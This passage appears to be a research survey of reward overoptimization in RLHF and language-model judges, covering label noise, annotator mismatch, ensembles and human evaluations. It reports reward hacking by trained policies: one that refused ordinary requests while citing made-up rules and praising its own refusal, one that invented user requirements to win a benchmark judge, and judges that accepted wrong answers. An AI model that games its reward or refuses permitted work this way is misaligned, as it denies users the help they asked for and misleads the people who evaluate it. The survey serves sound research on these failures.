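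Both rates are below 17.5%, a noise level at which the best-of-n experiment showed no decline. So adding enough random noise to match human variability probably wouldn't have reproduced human overoptimization, and human labels must also be harder to learn from in some other way. This inference is only suggestive, because it rests on a few curves whose win rates are uncertain by nearly two points.

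A more basic limitation is that the same source supplies the labels and scores the policy in each condition, so the curves can show reward-model error but not annotator mismatch. In the GPT-4 condition, the win rate could rise even as the policy moves away from what people want. In fact, people gave the policy trained on GPT-4's labels a higher win rate than the one trained on the noisy pool's labels, but the simulated curves could not have shown this.

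The researchers estimated annotator mismatch separately, on a fixed set of pairs, by comparing the majority vote of four simulated labels with the majority vote of four people. The two votes disagreed on 38% of pairs for the simulated pool and 33% for a GPT-4 prompt. Some of this disagreement comes from chance, since four people are too few for a stable majority. With random label flips added, the pool's disagreement fell to 35%. Random flips can't bring an annotator closer to people, so the estimates must be uncertain by at least a few points.

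People and the pool had similar preferences on the two features of style that the researchers examined, length and lists. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the pool 64%. People preferred responses containing lists 69% of the time, and the pool 63%.

### Clean and flipped labels in later experiments

In a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues compared clean labels with labels of which 25% had been flipped. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences, as the gold model. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels, usually with 44 million parameters.

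They found overoptimization difficult to observe in best-of-n sampling without flipped labels, even with 12,500 samples, so they flipped some labels to make it visible. But the average curve hid differences between five reward models fitted to the same clean labels with different random seeds. Some of them did overoptimize, though the one with the worst loss on held-out pairs did not. Held-out loss, the usual test of a reward model, therefore did not show which ones a policy could exploit.

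With enough optimization, the gold score can fall even when no labels are flipped, as Gao and colleagues had found. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw the same with newer models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. Most of the standard methods they tested overoptimized, including plain PPO and PPO with ensembles of reward models. When they flipped 15% of the labels for one of the reward models, every method ended with a lower gold score.

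Dai and colleagues also examined where the reward model made errors. They split the policy's responses by whether they contained any token that would hardly ever appear at that point in the reward model's training data. They then paired each response with one from the starting policy and checked whether the reward model and the gold model ranked the pair the same way. Over three PPO runs, the two models' rankings matched on 72–76% of pairs when the policy's response contained no such token, but on only 58–62% when it contained one. The share of responses with such a token grew during training, so the policy was moving toward responses that the reward model ranked less accurately, even though no labels had been flipped.

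Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found that flipped labels determined whether a policy got worse within a single PPO run. They trained one policy against a reward model fitted to clean labels and another against a reward model fitted to labels of which 30% had been flipped, then scored both policies with a separate open reward model. The first policy kept improving, while the second improved and then got worse, and moved further from the starting policy in KL divergence. The win rate was 74.3% for the first policy and 48.7% for the second.

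These experiments suggest that flips make the peak come earlier but don't create it. Even without flips, the reward model has errors because it was trained on a limited number of responses. Flips make those errors larger relative to the real preferences, so the errors dominate after less optimization. If that is right, the GPT-4 curve in AlpacaFarm kept rising because the researchers stopped before its peak, and it isn't evidence that consistent labels prevent overoptimization.

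In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4's scores, without flipping any labels. When GPT-4o compared the PPO policy with the starting policy, it preferred the PPO policy 50.8% of the time after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. The researchers call this a severe decline under human evaluation, but the drop is four percentage points, and GPT-4o stood in for the human evaluators. Because GPT-4 supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results, the drop could also reflect a difference between the two models' preferences.

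### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models fitted to the same labels make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues tested this with five reward models $R_1, \dots, R_5$ at a time. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average,

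$$R(x,y) = \bar R(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(R_i(x,y) - \bar R(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose all five models give one response 2 points, while four give another response 1 point and the fifth gives it 8. The second response has the higher average, 2.4, so a policy trained on averages will favour it. But its lowest score is 1, and the disagreement penalty with $\lambda$ at 0.5 reduces its average to −1.5. Using the lowest score or the penalised average therefore favours the first response, which scores 2 under both rules.

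In best-of-n sampling, all three rules beat the typical single reward model in final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when some labels were flipped. With flipped labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). Without an ensemble, preventing it required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's gold score.

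Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO. When the policy maximized the average score, the variance between the models roughly tripled with clean labels. With flipped labels, it started much higher and still grew about two and a half times. With the disagreement penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The growing disagreement is direct evidence that optimization leads a policy toward responses on which reward models are unreliable.

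Later results were more mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used AlpacaFarm data with 25% of the labels flipped and found that an ensemble prevented overoptimization only if its members had trained for at least three passes over the data. Dai and colleagues found that ensembles of four failed even with clean labels. They suggest that all the members may overrate the same unfamiliar responses, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

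Annotator mismatch causes this problem. If a simulated annotator overvalues length, every reward model trained on its labels will overvalue length too. In one example from Coste and colleagues' experiments, the prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right airport but repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the disagreement penalty repeated itself much less, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The ensemble reduced the padding, but it couldn't correct for inaccuracy that the labels hadn't trained its members to penalize.

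Collecting new labels during training also reduces only reward-model error. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly retrained reward models in AlpacaFarm and optimized the policy again each time. Overoptimization tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the benchmark's true preferences.

### Human disagreement is not a coin toss

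Random flipping is equally likely to change the label of any pair, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. The same paper estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic, are noisy.

But some of these labels may not be mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues give examples from HH-RLHF that were hard for their reward models to learn. In one, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the labeller preferred a response that gave advice over one that refused. People judging helpfulness would consistently disagree with people judging harmlessness about this pair.

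In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks or different tastes in response style, and concluded that treating disagreement as simple noise is a mistake.

The reason labels disagree matters for optimization. Suppose 60% of people like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. If a different person labels each pair, the labels split 60/40, just as they would if everyone slightly preferred short answers and sometimes chose carelessly. In both cases the reward model learns to favour short answers, and training makes the policy write them consistently. Everyone gains if the disagreement came from carelessness, but if it came from a difference in taste, 40% of people get answers they like less, and collecting more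 labels won't help them.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging over conflicting preferences creates spurious patterns in the reward model, which policies then exploit. AlpacaFarm offers some evidence against this, at least for mild conflicts. Its pool included one simulated annotator told to favour long responses and another told to favour short ones, and training on the pool's labels without random flips produced no overoptimization. However, most of the variation in the pool came from differences between the three underlying models, which may be a poor substitute for differences between people.

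Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) try to model how annotators disagree in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote. For each annotator, they estimate the probability of giving each label when the true preference is for one response, for the other, or for neither, which can capture habits such as declaring too many ties. They then give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. The method assumes that each pair has a true preference, so it suits disagreement from careless labelling better than disagreement from differences in taste.

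Tests with artificial noise can also make systematic error look less harmful than it is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares random noise in graded ratings with systematic shifts like those a miscalibrated annotator might produce. As the share of random ratings rose from 25% to 50%, accuracy on a reward-model benchmark fell from 80% to 76%. Systematic shifts made almost no difference. But these shifts were uniform, and systematic error is harmful when it favours some responses over others.

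Methods that filter out bad labels face a similar problem. *Two Minds Better Than One* proposes training two reward models side by side, each of which chooses the other's training pairs by dropping those it fits worst. When 40% of the labels were randomly flipped, 83% of the worst-fitting pairs had flipped labels, and the method raised benchmark accuracy from 64% to 74%. It works because random flips contradict the pattern in the other labels. But a simulated annotator that consistently favours longer answers creates a pattern of its own. The filter would keep those labels and might discard the occasional one that correctly favours a better, shorter answer.

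## What human raters say about policies trained on simulated feedback

Researchers need human raters to check whether people share a simulated annotator's consistent preferences, because filters and ensembles can't test this. In studies that have used human raters, people usually prefer the trained policy to the one it started from. But their ratings often show less improvement than the simulated annotator's, and sometimes show none.

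### AlpacaFarm's transfer test

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether policies trained on AlpacaFarm's simulated labels would please people. For each of 805 instructions, crowdworkers compared each policy's response with one from the reference model, Davinci003.

| Labels used for PPO | Win rate with people | Change from starting policy (points) | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
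| None (starting policy) | 44% | – | – |
| Simulated pool with 25% flips | 43% | −1 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% | +6 | 2.5 |
| People | 55% | +11 | 4.6 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2} \times 1.7 = 2.4$ points. A difference below about 4.7 points could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably a little smaller, because every policy answered the same instructions.

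Human raters saw no detectable improvement from training on the noisy pool's labels. But when the pool judged the results without label flips, training raised the policy's win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, or about four standard errors.

These results help separate reward-model error from annotator mismatch. The reward model had learned enough of the pool's preferences for the policy to win 10 more comparisons in every 100 when the pool judged them. Reward-model error may have limited that gain, but it can't explain why people saw none. The 11-point difference between the change in the pool's win rate and the change in people's is annotator mismatch, and it is more than three times its standard error. The pool's win rate for the policy went from about 8 points below people's before training to about 4 points above it afterwards.

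The pool and the human raters also disagreed about models that the researchers hadn't trained. The pool gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79% and ChatGPT 61%, while people gave them 70% and 53%. Nine of the pool's 13 annotators were prompts to these two models, so part of the difference may come from judges' tendency to favour models like themselves. With gaps this large, comparing a simulated win rate with a human one reveals little, and the change in win rate during training is more informative.

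Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt raised the human win rate by 6 points, so simulated labels can produce a policy that people like better. It also beat training on the noisy pool's labels by 7 points, or nearly three standard errors. But none of the GPT-4 labels were flipped, and they came from a stronger model than most of the pool's labels, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

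The 5-point gap between the policies trained on GPT-4's labels and on people's labels is barely large enough to rule out chance. If it is real, annotator mismatch is the likely cause. Reward-model error should have favoured the GPT-4 policy, because GPT-4's labels are more consistent and therefore easier to learn from. But the policy trained on human labels also had an advantage, because the same group of crowdworkers supplied its labels and rated its responses. These workers tended to prefer longer responses, and PPO more than doubled the average length. The gap might be smaller with other raters.

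Dubois and colleagues conclude that the simulator that best imitates people's variability trains worse policies than a consistent one. The variable simulator can still help researchers choose a training method, even if training on its labels doesn't improve a policy in people's judgment. They ranked models and methods by simulated results and by human results, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models they had trained themselves.

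### Gains that people confirmed

Lee and colleagues found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones. They used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label preferences for training a much smaller version, then collected about 18,000 human ratings of the results. The table gives the first policy's win rate in each pair, with estimates for responses of equal length in brackets.

| Comparison | Summarization | Helpful dialogue |
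|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting policy | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| Direct scoring against starting policy | 74% (65%) | 66% |

For a third task, harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They considered 64% of the starting policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the policy trained on AI labels.

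To estimate win rates at equal length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that used the ratio of the two responses' lengths to predict which would win. In summarization, this adjustment lowered the AI-label policy's win rate against the starting policy from 71% to 59%, and it lowered the human-label policy's win rate similarly. The AI-label policy's summaries averaged 164 characters and the human-label policy's 161, compared with 132 for the starting policy, so simulated labels encouraged length hardly more than human labels did.

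The two policies tied even though the reward model fitted to AI labels was worse at predicting human preferences. Its accuracy was 74% in summarization and 68% in helpful dialogue, compared with 79% and 76% for the reward model fitted to human labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the result.

However, the raters saw carefully chosen policies. Training ran for eight passes over the data, with a KL penalty. The researchers picked four checkpoints with high rewards, used a language model to compare the checkpoints' responses with the starting policy's, and read a dozen examples themselves before choosing one. If a policy had become obviously worse late in training, this procedure would probably have discarded it before raters saw it. The researchers also deleted stray full stops and spaces that the trained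 policies had begun adding to the ends of summaries, possibly as a form of reward hacking. Their results show that training on AI labels can produce a policy that people like, but not how much further training can safely go.

The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, of Reddit users' preferences. After adjusting for length, they found no meaningful improvement with either kind of label.

The researchers noticed different faults in the two policies' summaries. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the post never mentioned. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended by asking how to get over something when the post had not asked that. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

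In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a gain after training a 7-billion-parameter model for about 800 steps, compared with 30 or 40 PPO steps in AlpacaFarm. Each step used 512 responses, and the KL penalty was very weak. A judge supplied most of the reward by checking responses against a rubric and rating them overall, while code checked explicit requirements such as length.

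They then paired the trained policy's responses to 150 prompts with the starting policy's. Three people without special expertise and four language models chose between the responses in each pair without knowing which policy had written which.

| Raters | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting policy better | Trained policy's share, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% | 85% |
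| Majority of four judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 83% |

The judges preferred the trained policy more often than people did, but they also preferred the starting policy more often, because they had fewer ties. When ties are left out, people favoured the trained policy as strongly as the judges did. This comparison is rough because people could declare a tie whenever neither response seemed clearly better, whereas most of the judges' ties presumably came from a rule that counted a pair as tied if the judge's choice changed when the order of the responses was swapped.

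One of the four judges, Qwen3.5-397B, belonged to the same model family as the judge used in training. It preferred the trained policy 62% of the time, slightly more often than the other three (57% to 60%). If training had exploited weaknesses specific to that family, the difference would probably be larger.

The result may not extend to stronger policies. Of the four models that Weng and colleagues trained, people rated only the one with the lowest benchmark scores, which had plenty of room for improvements that both judges and people would notice. The researchers describe the test as a small diagnostic check. But 76 wins against 13 losses is far beyond chance, and good evidence that a weak policy can be trained against a judge for 800 steps without getting worse by human ratings.

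Experts have also confirmed a gain on a specialized task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after training with rubric-based rewards. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of annotations, and when they agreed unanimously, it won 31 comparisons and lost 2. The average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but a small improvement can produce a high win rate if people notice it consistently.

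### A gap that widened during training

People can see a real improvement in a policy while the judge increasingly overrates it. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu et al., 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to role-play social situations, such as one character trying to persuade another to join a trip. GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on highly rated conversations, first ones between two GPT-4 agents and then ones the model had produced itself. This is much lighter optimization than reinforcement learning, because GPT-4's ratings only determine which conversations the model imitates.

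The researchers then asked people to rate the model on 14 difficult tasks.

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Trained Mistral model | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 rated the trained model almost as highly as GPT-4 itself, but people rated it about a point lower than GPT-4. People still rated it above the original Mistral model overall, and found it more believable and better at maintaining relationships. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's grew as training went on.

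Neither general leniency nor a preference for its own writing explains why GPT-4 overrated the trained model more than the GPT-4 agent. Leniency would have raised both agents' ratings by similar amounts, and a preference for its own writing should have helped the GPT-4 agent most. Training on conversations selected by GPT-4's ratings may have taught the model to do things that GPT-4 overvalues. The model may also have learned GPT-4's conversational style without the same skill, since it began by imitating GPT-4.

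The researchers chose goal completion as the training signal because earlier work found that GPT-4's ratings matched people's better on it than on six other qualities. Despite this good agreement before training, the gap between the two sets of ratings widened. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 14 tasks.

### Essays rewritten for a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed human ratings fall without any training. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. A language model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model, acting as author, then rewrote it. They ran five rounds of this with GPT-3.5 and five with GPT-4.

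Three people then graded each version using the judge's rubric. No grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions. A fresh copy of the judge, with the same model and instructions, also scored each version. It saw only that version, not the earlier exchange between judge and author, and its scores did not affect the rewriting.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and people scored the original essays similarly, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than people did. Its scores levelled off at a high value, while people's scores fell at the last revision. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to people's throughout. With GPT-4, the judge also scored essays higher than people did, but people's scores were rising by the later revisions.

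The rubric scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, and style separately. With GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation was the only item on which both the judge and people saw continued improvement. On the other three, people saw improvement stop after one revision or reverse in the last few. A total score could hide this pattern because the judge was right about grammar and punctuation, the most mechanical part of the task.

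A fixed difference in taste between GPT-3.5 and people can't explain the result, because the fresh judge would then have overrated the later essays too. The history of the exchange must matter. Pan and colleagues tested this by letting the judge and the author each see either one or three previous rounds. The judge's scores diverged from people's when both saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When the two saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was not statistically significant.

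The researchers suspect that a model given the same history in both roles makes the same mistakes in both, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly scores as improvements. A simpler explanation is that the judge raises its scores because its history shows the author following its advice. That should also happen when the judge sees three rounds and the author only one, but the researchers found no significant gap in that setting. With 23 essays per setting, they could have missed a moderate gap, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

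The experiment shows that the same model's judgments, under the same rubric, can match people's in one context and differ in another. Judges that score each response separately during reinforcement learning resemble the fresh judge, so they should be less prone to this particular problem. Their preferences can still differ consistently from people's. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators hadn't worked with the policy before either, yet their ratings showed a 10-point gain where human ratings showed none.

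### How rarely people rate several stages of training

Finding out when people's approval peaked requires ratings at several stages of training, and Anthropic's original experiment with AI feedback is one of the few to have them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used people's labels for helpfulness and a language model's labels for harmlessness. The language model judged responses by short written principles, such as choosing the one a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. Crowdworkers then talked with 24 snapshots of models of various sizes, taken from different training runs and stages. At each turn they chose between two models' responses, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

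Crowdworkers rated the policies trained on AI labels as much more harmless than the policies they started from, and more harmless than policies trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. But the researchers found that too much training produced overoptimization. Some responses to harmful requests became too harsh, and others included stock reassurance. When asked whether white people are superior, one policy rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

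The researchers reduced such behaviour by rewriting some of the principles to discourage accusatory responses. A language model that reasons before choosing also tends to be almost certain of its choice, and policies trained on these near-certain labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers improved the results by limiting each probability to between 40% and 60%. For near-certain labels, this has the same average effect as randomly flipping 40% of them, but without the random errors.

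The late decline in harmlessness ratings that Bai and colleagues report occurred in policies trained entirely on human labels. The policy trained only to be helpful probably declined because it became more willing to assist with dangerous requests. For the policy trained to be both helpful and harmless, the researchers suspect a change in instructions. The people who labelled its training data simply chose the more harmless response, which was often evasive, but the crowdworkers who later rated the policy were told to prefer an explanation over an evasion when both were harmless. If so, the policy's ratings fell because it had learned to satisfy the first group, which means annotator mismatch can arise between two groups of people as well as between people and a language model.

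Steps, passes and rounds of revision aren't directly comparable, so the order below, from lightest to heaviest optimization, is only rough.

| Study | Amount of optimization | What people rated | Change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Five revisions, no training | All six versions | Fall at the last revision |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on selected conversations | The original model and successive trained ones | Improvement, but less than GPT-4's ratings suggest |
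| Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 labels | 30 PPO steps | Start and one checkpoint | Improvement |
| Dubois and colleagues, noisy pool | 40 PPO steps | Start and one checkpoint | No detectable change |
| Weng and colleagues | About 800 steps | Start and end | Improvement |
| Lee and colleagues | Up to eight passes over the data | Start and one chosen checkpoint | Improvement |
| Bai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with a set of about 1.3 million prompts | Several snapshots | Improvement in harmlessness |

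The amount of optimization alone doesn't determine how people rate the result. The policy trained on the noisy pool's labels gained nothing in human ratings after 40 steps, while Weng and colleagues' policy improved over 800 steps. The later experiment had a much stronger judge, used code to check some requirements exactly, and had no fitted reward model to introduce its own errors. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most.

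Many recent studies use people only to check the judge that measures the results. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors rated 200 comparisons drawn from all checkpoints of one training run, whose reward came from human preference data. One preferred the policy's response to the reference in 70% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. Each agreed with the judge on about 75% of the comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 78%.

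High overall agreement between the judge and human raters is reassuring about the run as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the judge became less reliable as training went on. Suppose the judge agreed with people 80% of the time at the first eight of ten checkpoints but only 55% of the time at the last two. With 20 comparisons per checkpoint, overall agreement would still be 75%. Separate figures for early and late checkpoints could reveal the decline, although 40 late comparisons would give only a rough estimate.

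*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar check, in which its three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without knowing which model or training step had produced them. The judge's rankings agreed with the authors' about as well as the authors' agreed with one another, though in some settings the judge rated responses less harmful than the authors did. The researchers therefore trust it to track changes during training but not to measure absolute levels of harmfulness. That is reasonable if the judge's leniency stays constant during training, but agreement pooled over all the responses can't establish that it does.

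Other studies evaluate their trained policies only with a stronger language model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) both use GPT-OSS-120B.

Only two of these studies, by Bai and colleagues in 2022 and Wang and colleagues in 2024, have separate human ratings for more than one stage of training on a language model's judgments. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 does. Cost is only part of the reason, since Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one policy on all 805 instructions, and evaluating ten checkpoints of a similar run at that rate would have cost about $2,400.

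## What policies learn when a language model's verdict is the reward

Researchers can find out what a policy has learned from a judge without human ratings, by reading the policy's responses or checking them against an answer key. Several did so in 2026 and found that judges rewarded needless refusals and wrong answers.

### Three policies and a family of judges

The most thorough of these experiments is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. Judges that reason before scoring do better on judging benchmarks than judges that score immediately. Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges also provide better rewards for training.

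Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses that various language models had written to a wide range of prompts, giving each a whole number from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce about 164,000 of these scores. Some of the models learned to output the score directly. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. These reasoning judges then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

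$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat s$ is the trained judge's. A judge that is three points off earns 0.89, and one that returns no valid score earns −1. The second stage helped mainly by fixing malformed output, such as endless repetition, which had affected 5–10% of judgments.

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already trained as assistants. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, eight in this case, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, as in Lee and colleagues' direct scoring. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about five days on 32 graphics processors, plus another 32 to run a reasoning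 judge. During training, the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts that it hadn't trained on.

This design is the same as that of Gao and colleagues' experiment, except that judges replace the reward models, so here too the curves can't show how far the gold judge's verdicts differ from people's.

### Judges that answer at once

When the judge didn't reason, most policies eventually earned its maximum score of 9. By the end of training, however, the gold judge's scores showed severe reward hacking in every policy. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline that followed, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

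A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.1 with their largest judge, and the gold judge's scores showed similar hacking each time. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early.

Size helped more in a shorter experiment in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026). Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math problems, with a judge deciding whether each solution was right without seeing the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted from the smaller policy.

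| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger judges were much harder to exploit. But the last two judges are about as large as the best one and did far worse, so size alone is a poor predictor. Most of these runs stopped within 250 steps, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest a large judge may only take longer to exploit.

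### Reasoning judges and the policy that refused

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. A researcher who saw only the curves would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem, at least for judges above a certain size. (Policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse, though less severely than with its non-reasoning counterpart.)

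Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, cited a rule it had made up to forbid each one, and added notes praising its own refusal. In one example they print, the gold judge treats the made-up rule as real and gives the refusal the top score.

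In preliminary runs, the researchers had seen policies write responses designed to win high scores, so they had already told the gold judge to treat any such response as very poor. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target the new pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. On its 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4%, and a fine-tuned Llama model almost nine times the policy's size scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1% against a stronger baseline.

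Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It wrote extra requirements into its responses as if the user had asked for them, and made sure to meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements, which put the baseline's response at a disadvantage. But the policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on the benchmark.

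The researchers' reading of the responses is the only human judgment in this experiment. It is enough to show that the final Llama policy is bad, since a user who asks for an essay on good habits doesn't get one. But it can't show when people's approval would have peaked. Responses from step 500, before the steep climb, may well have been better than the starting policy's, and the gold judge's curve doesn't show where improvement ended and exploitation began.

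### Why agreement on a test set predicted so little

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples. Alpha is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, and others on shorter reasoning.

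| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' results by the gold judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
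| 8 billion, imitating medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8 billion, imitating short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium-length reasoning |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the two produced opposite curves. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges were less than a point apart in agreement and also produced opposite curves. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric raised its agreement to 89.7, the highest of all, but did not prevent the hacking.

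Whether a judge had imitated the gold judge's full reasoning predicted the result much better. The researchers conclude that access to this reasoning is essential for training a good judge. But the strongest policy's responses suggest a less flattering explanation. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a response that one wrongly rewards is probably wrongly rewarded by the other too. A judge that learned only the scores would have weaknesses of its own, and the gold judge would give low scores to a policy that exploited them.

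This would also explain an apparent conflict with Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, whose policies usually reached higher peaks with judges that answered immediately. Their gold judge also answered immediately. In both experiments, policies scored highest with the gold judge when the training judge worked the same way. Neither result shows that reasoning brings a judge's verdicts closer to people's.

The 738 test examples came from the same collection of other models' responses as the training data, so they also had little chance of containing what the policies would later write. Suppose one ordinary response in 10,000 contains something that the judge badly overrates. A test set of 738 would contain no such response 93% of the time. A policy that writes 1,024 responses per training step would produce one about every ten steps even at the start, and each time the high reward would make the policy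 more likely to do it again.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests this reasoning with judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one. The researchers measured how often the starting policy wrote each of 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses per step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, which they call exposure. With 256 responses per step, a kind of answer that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, so the policy should learn it first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

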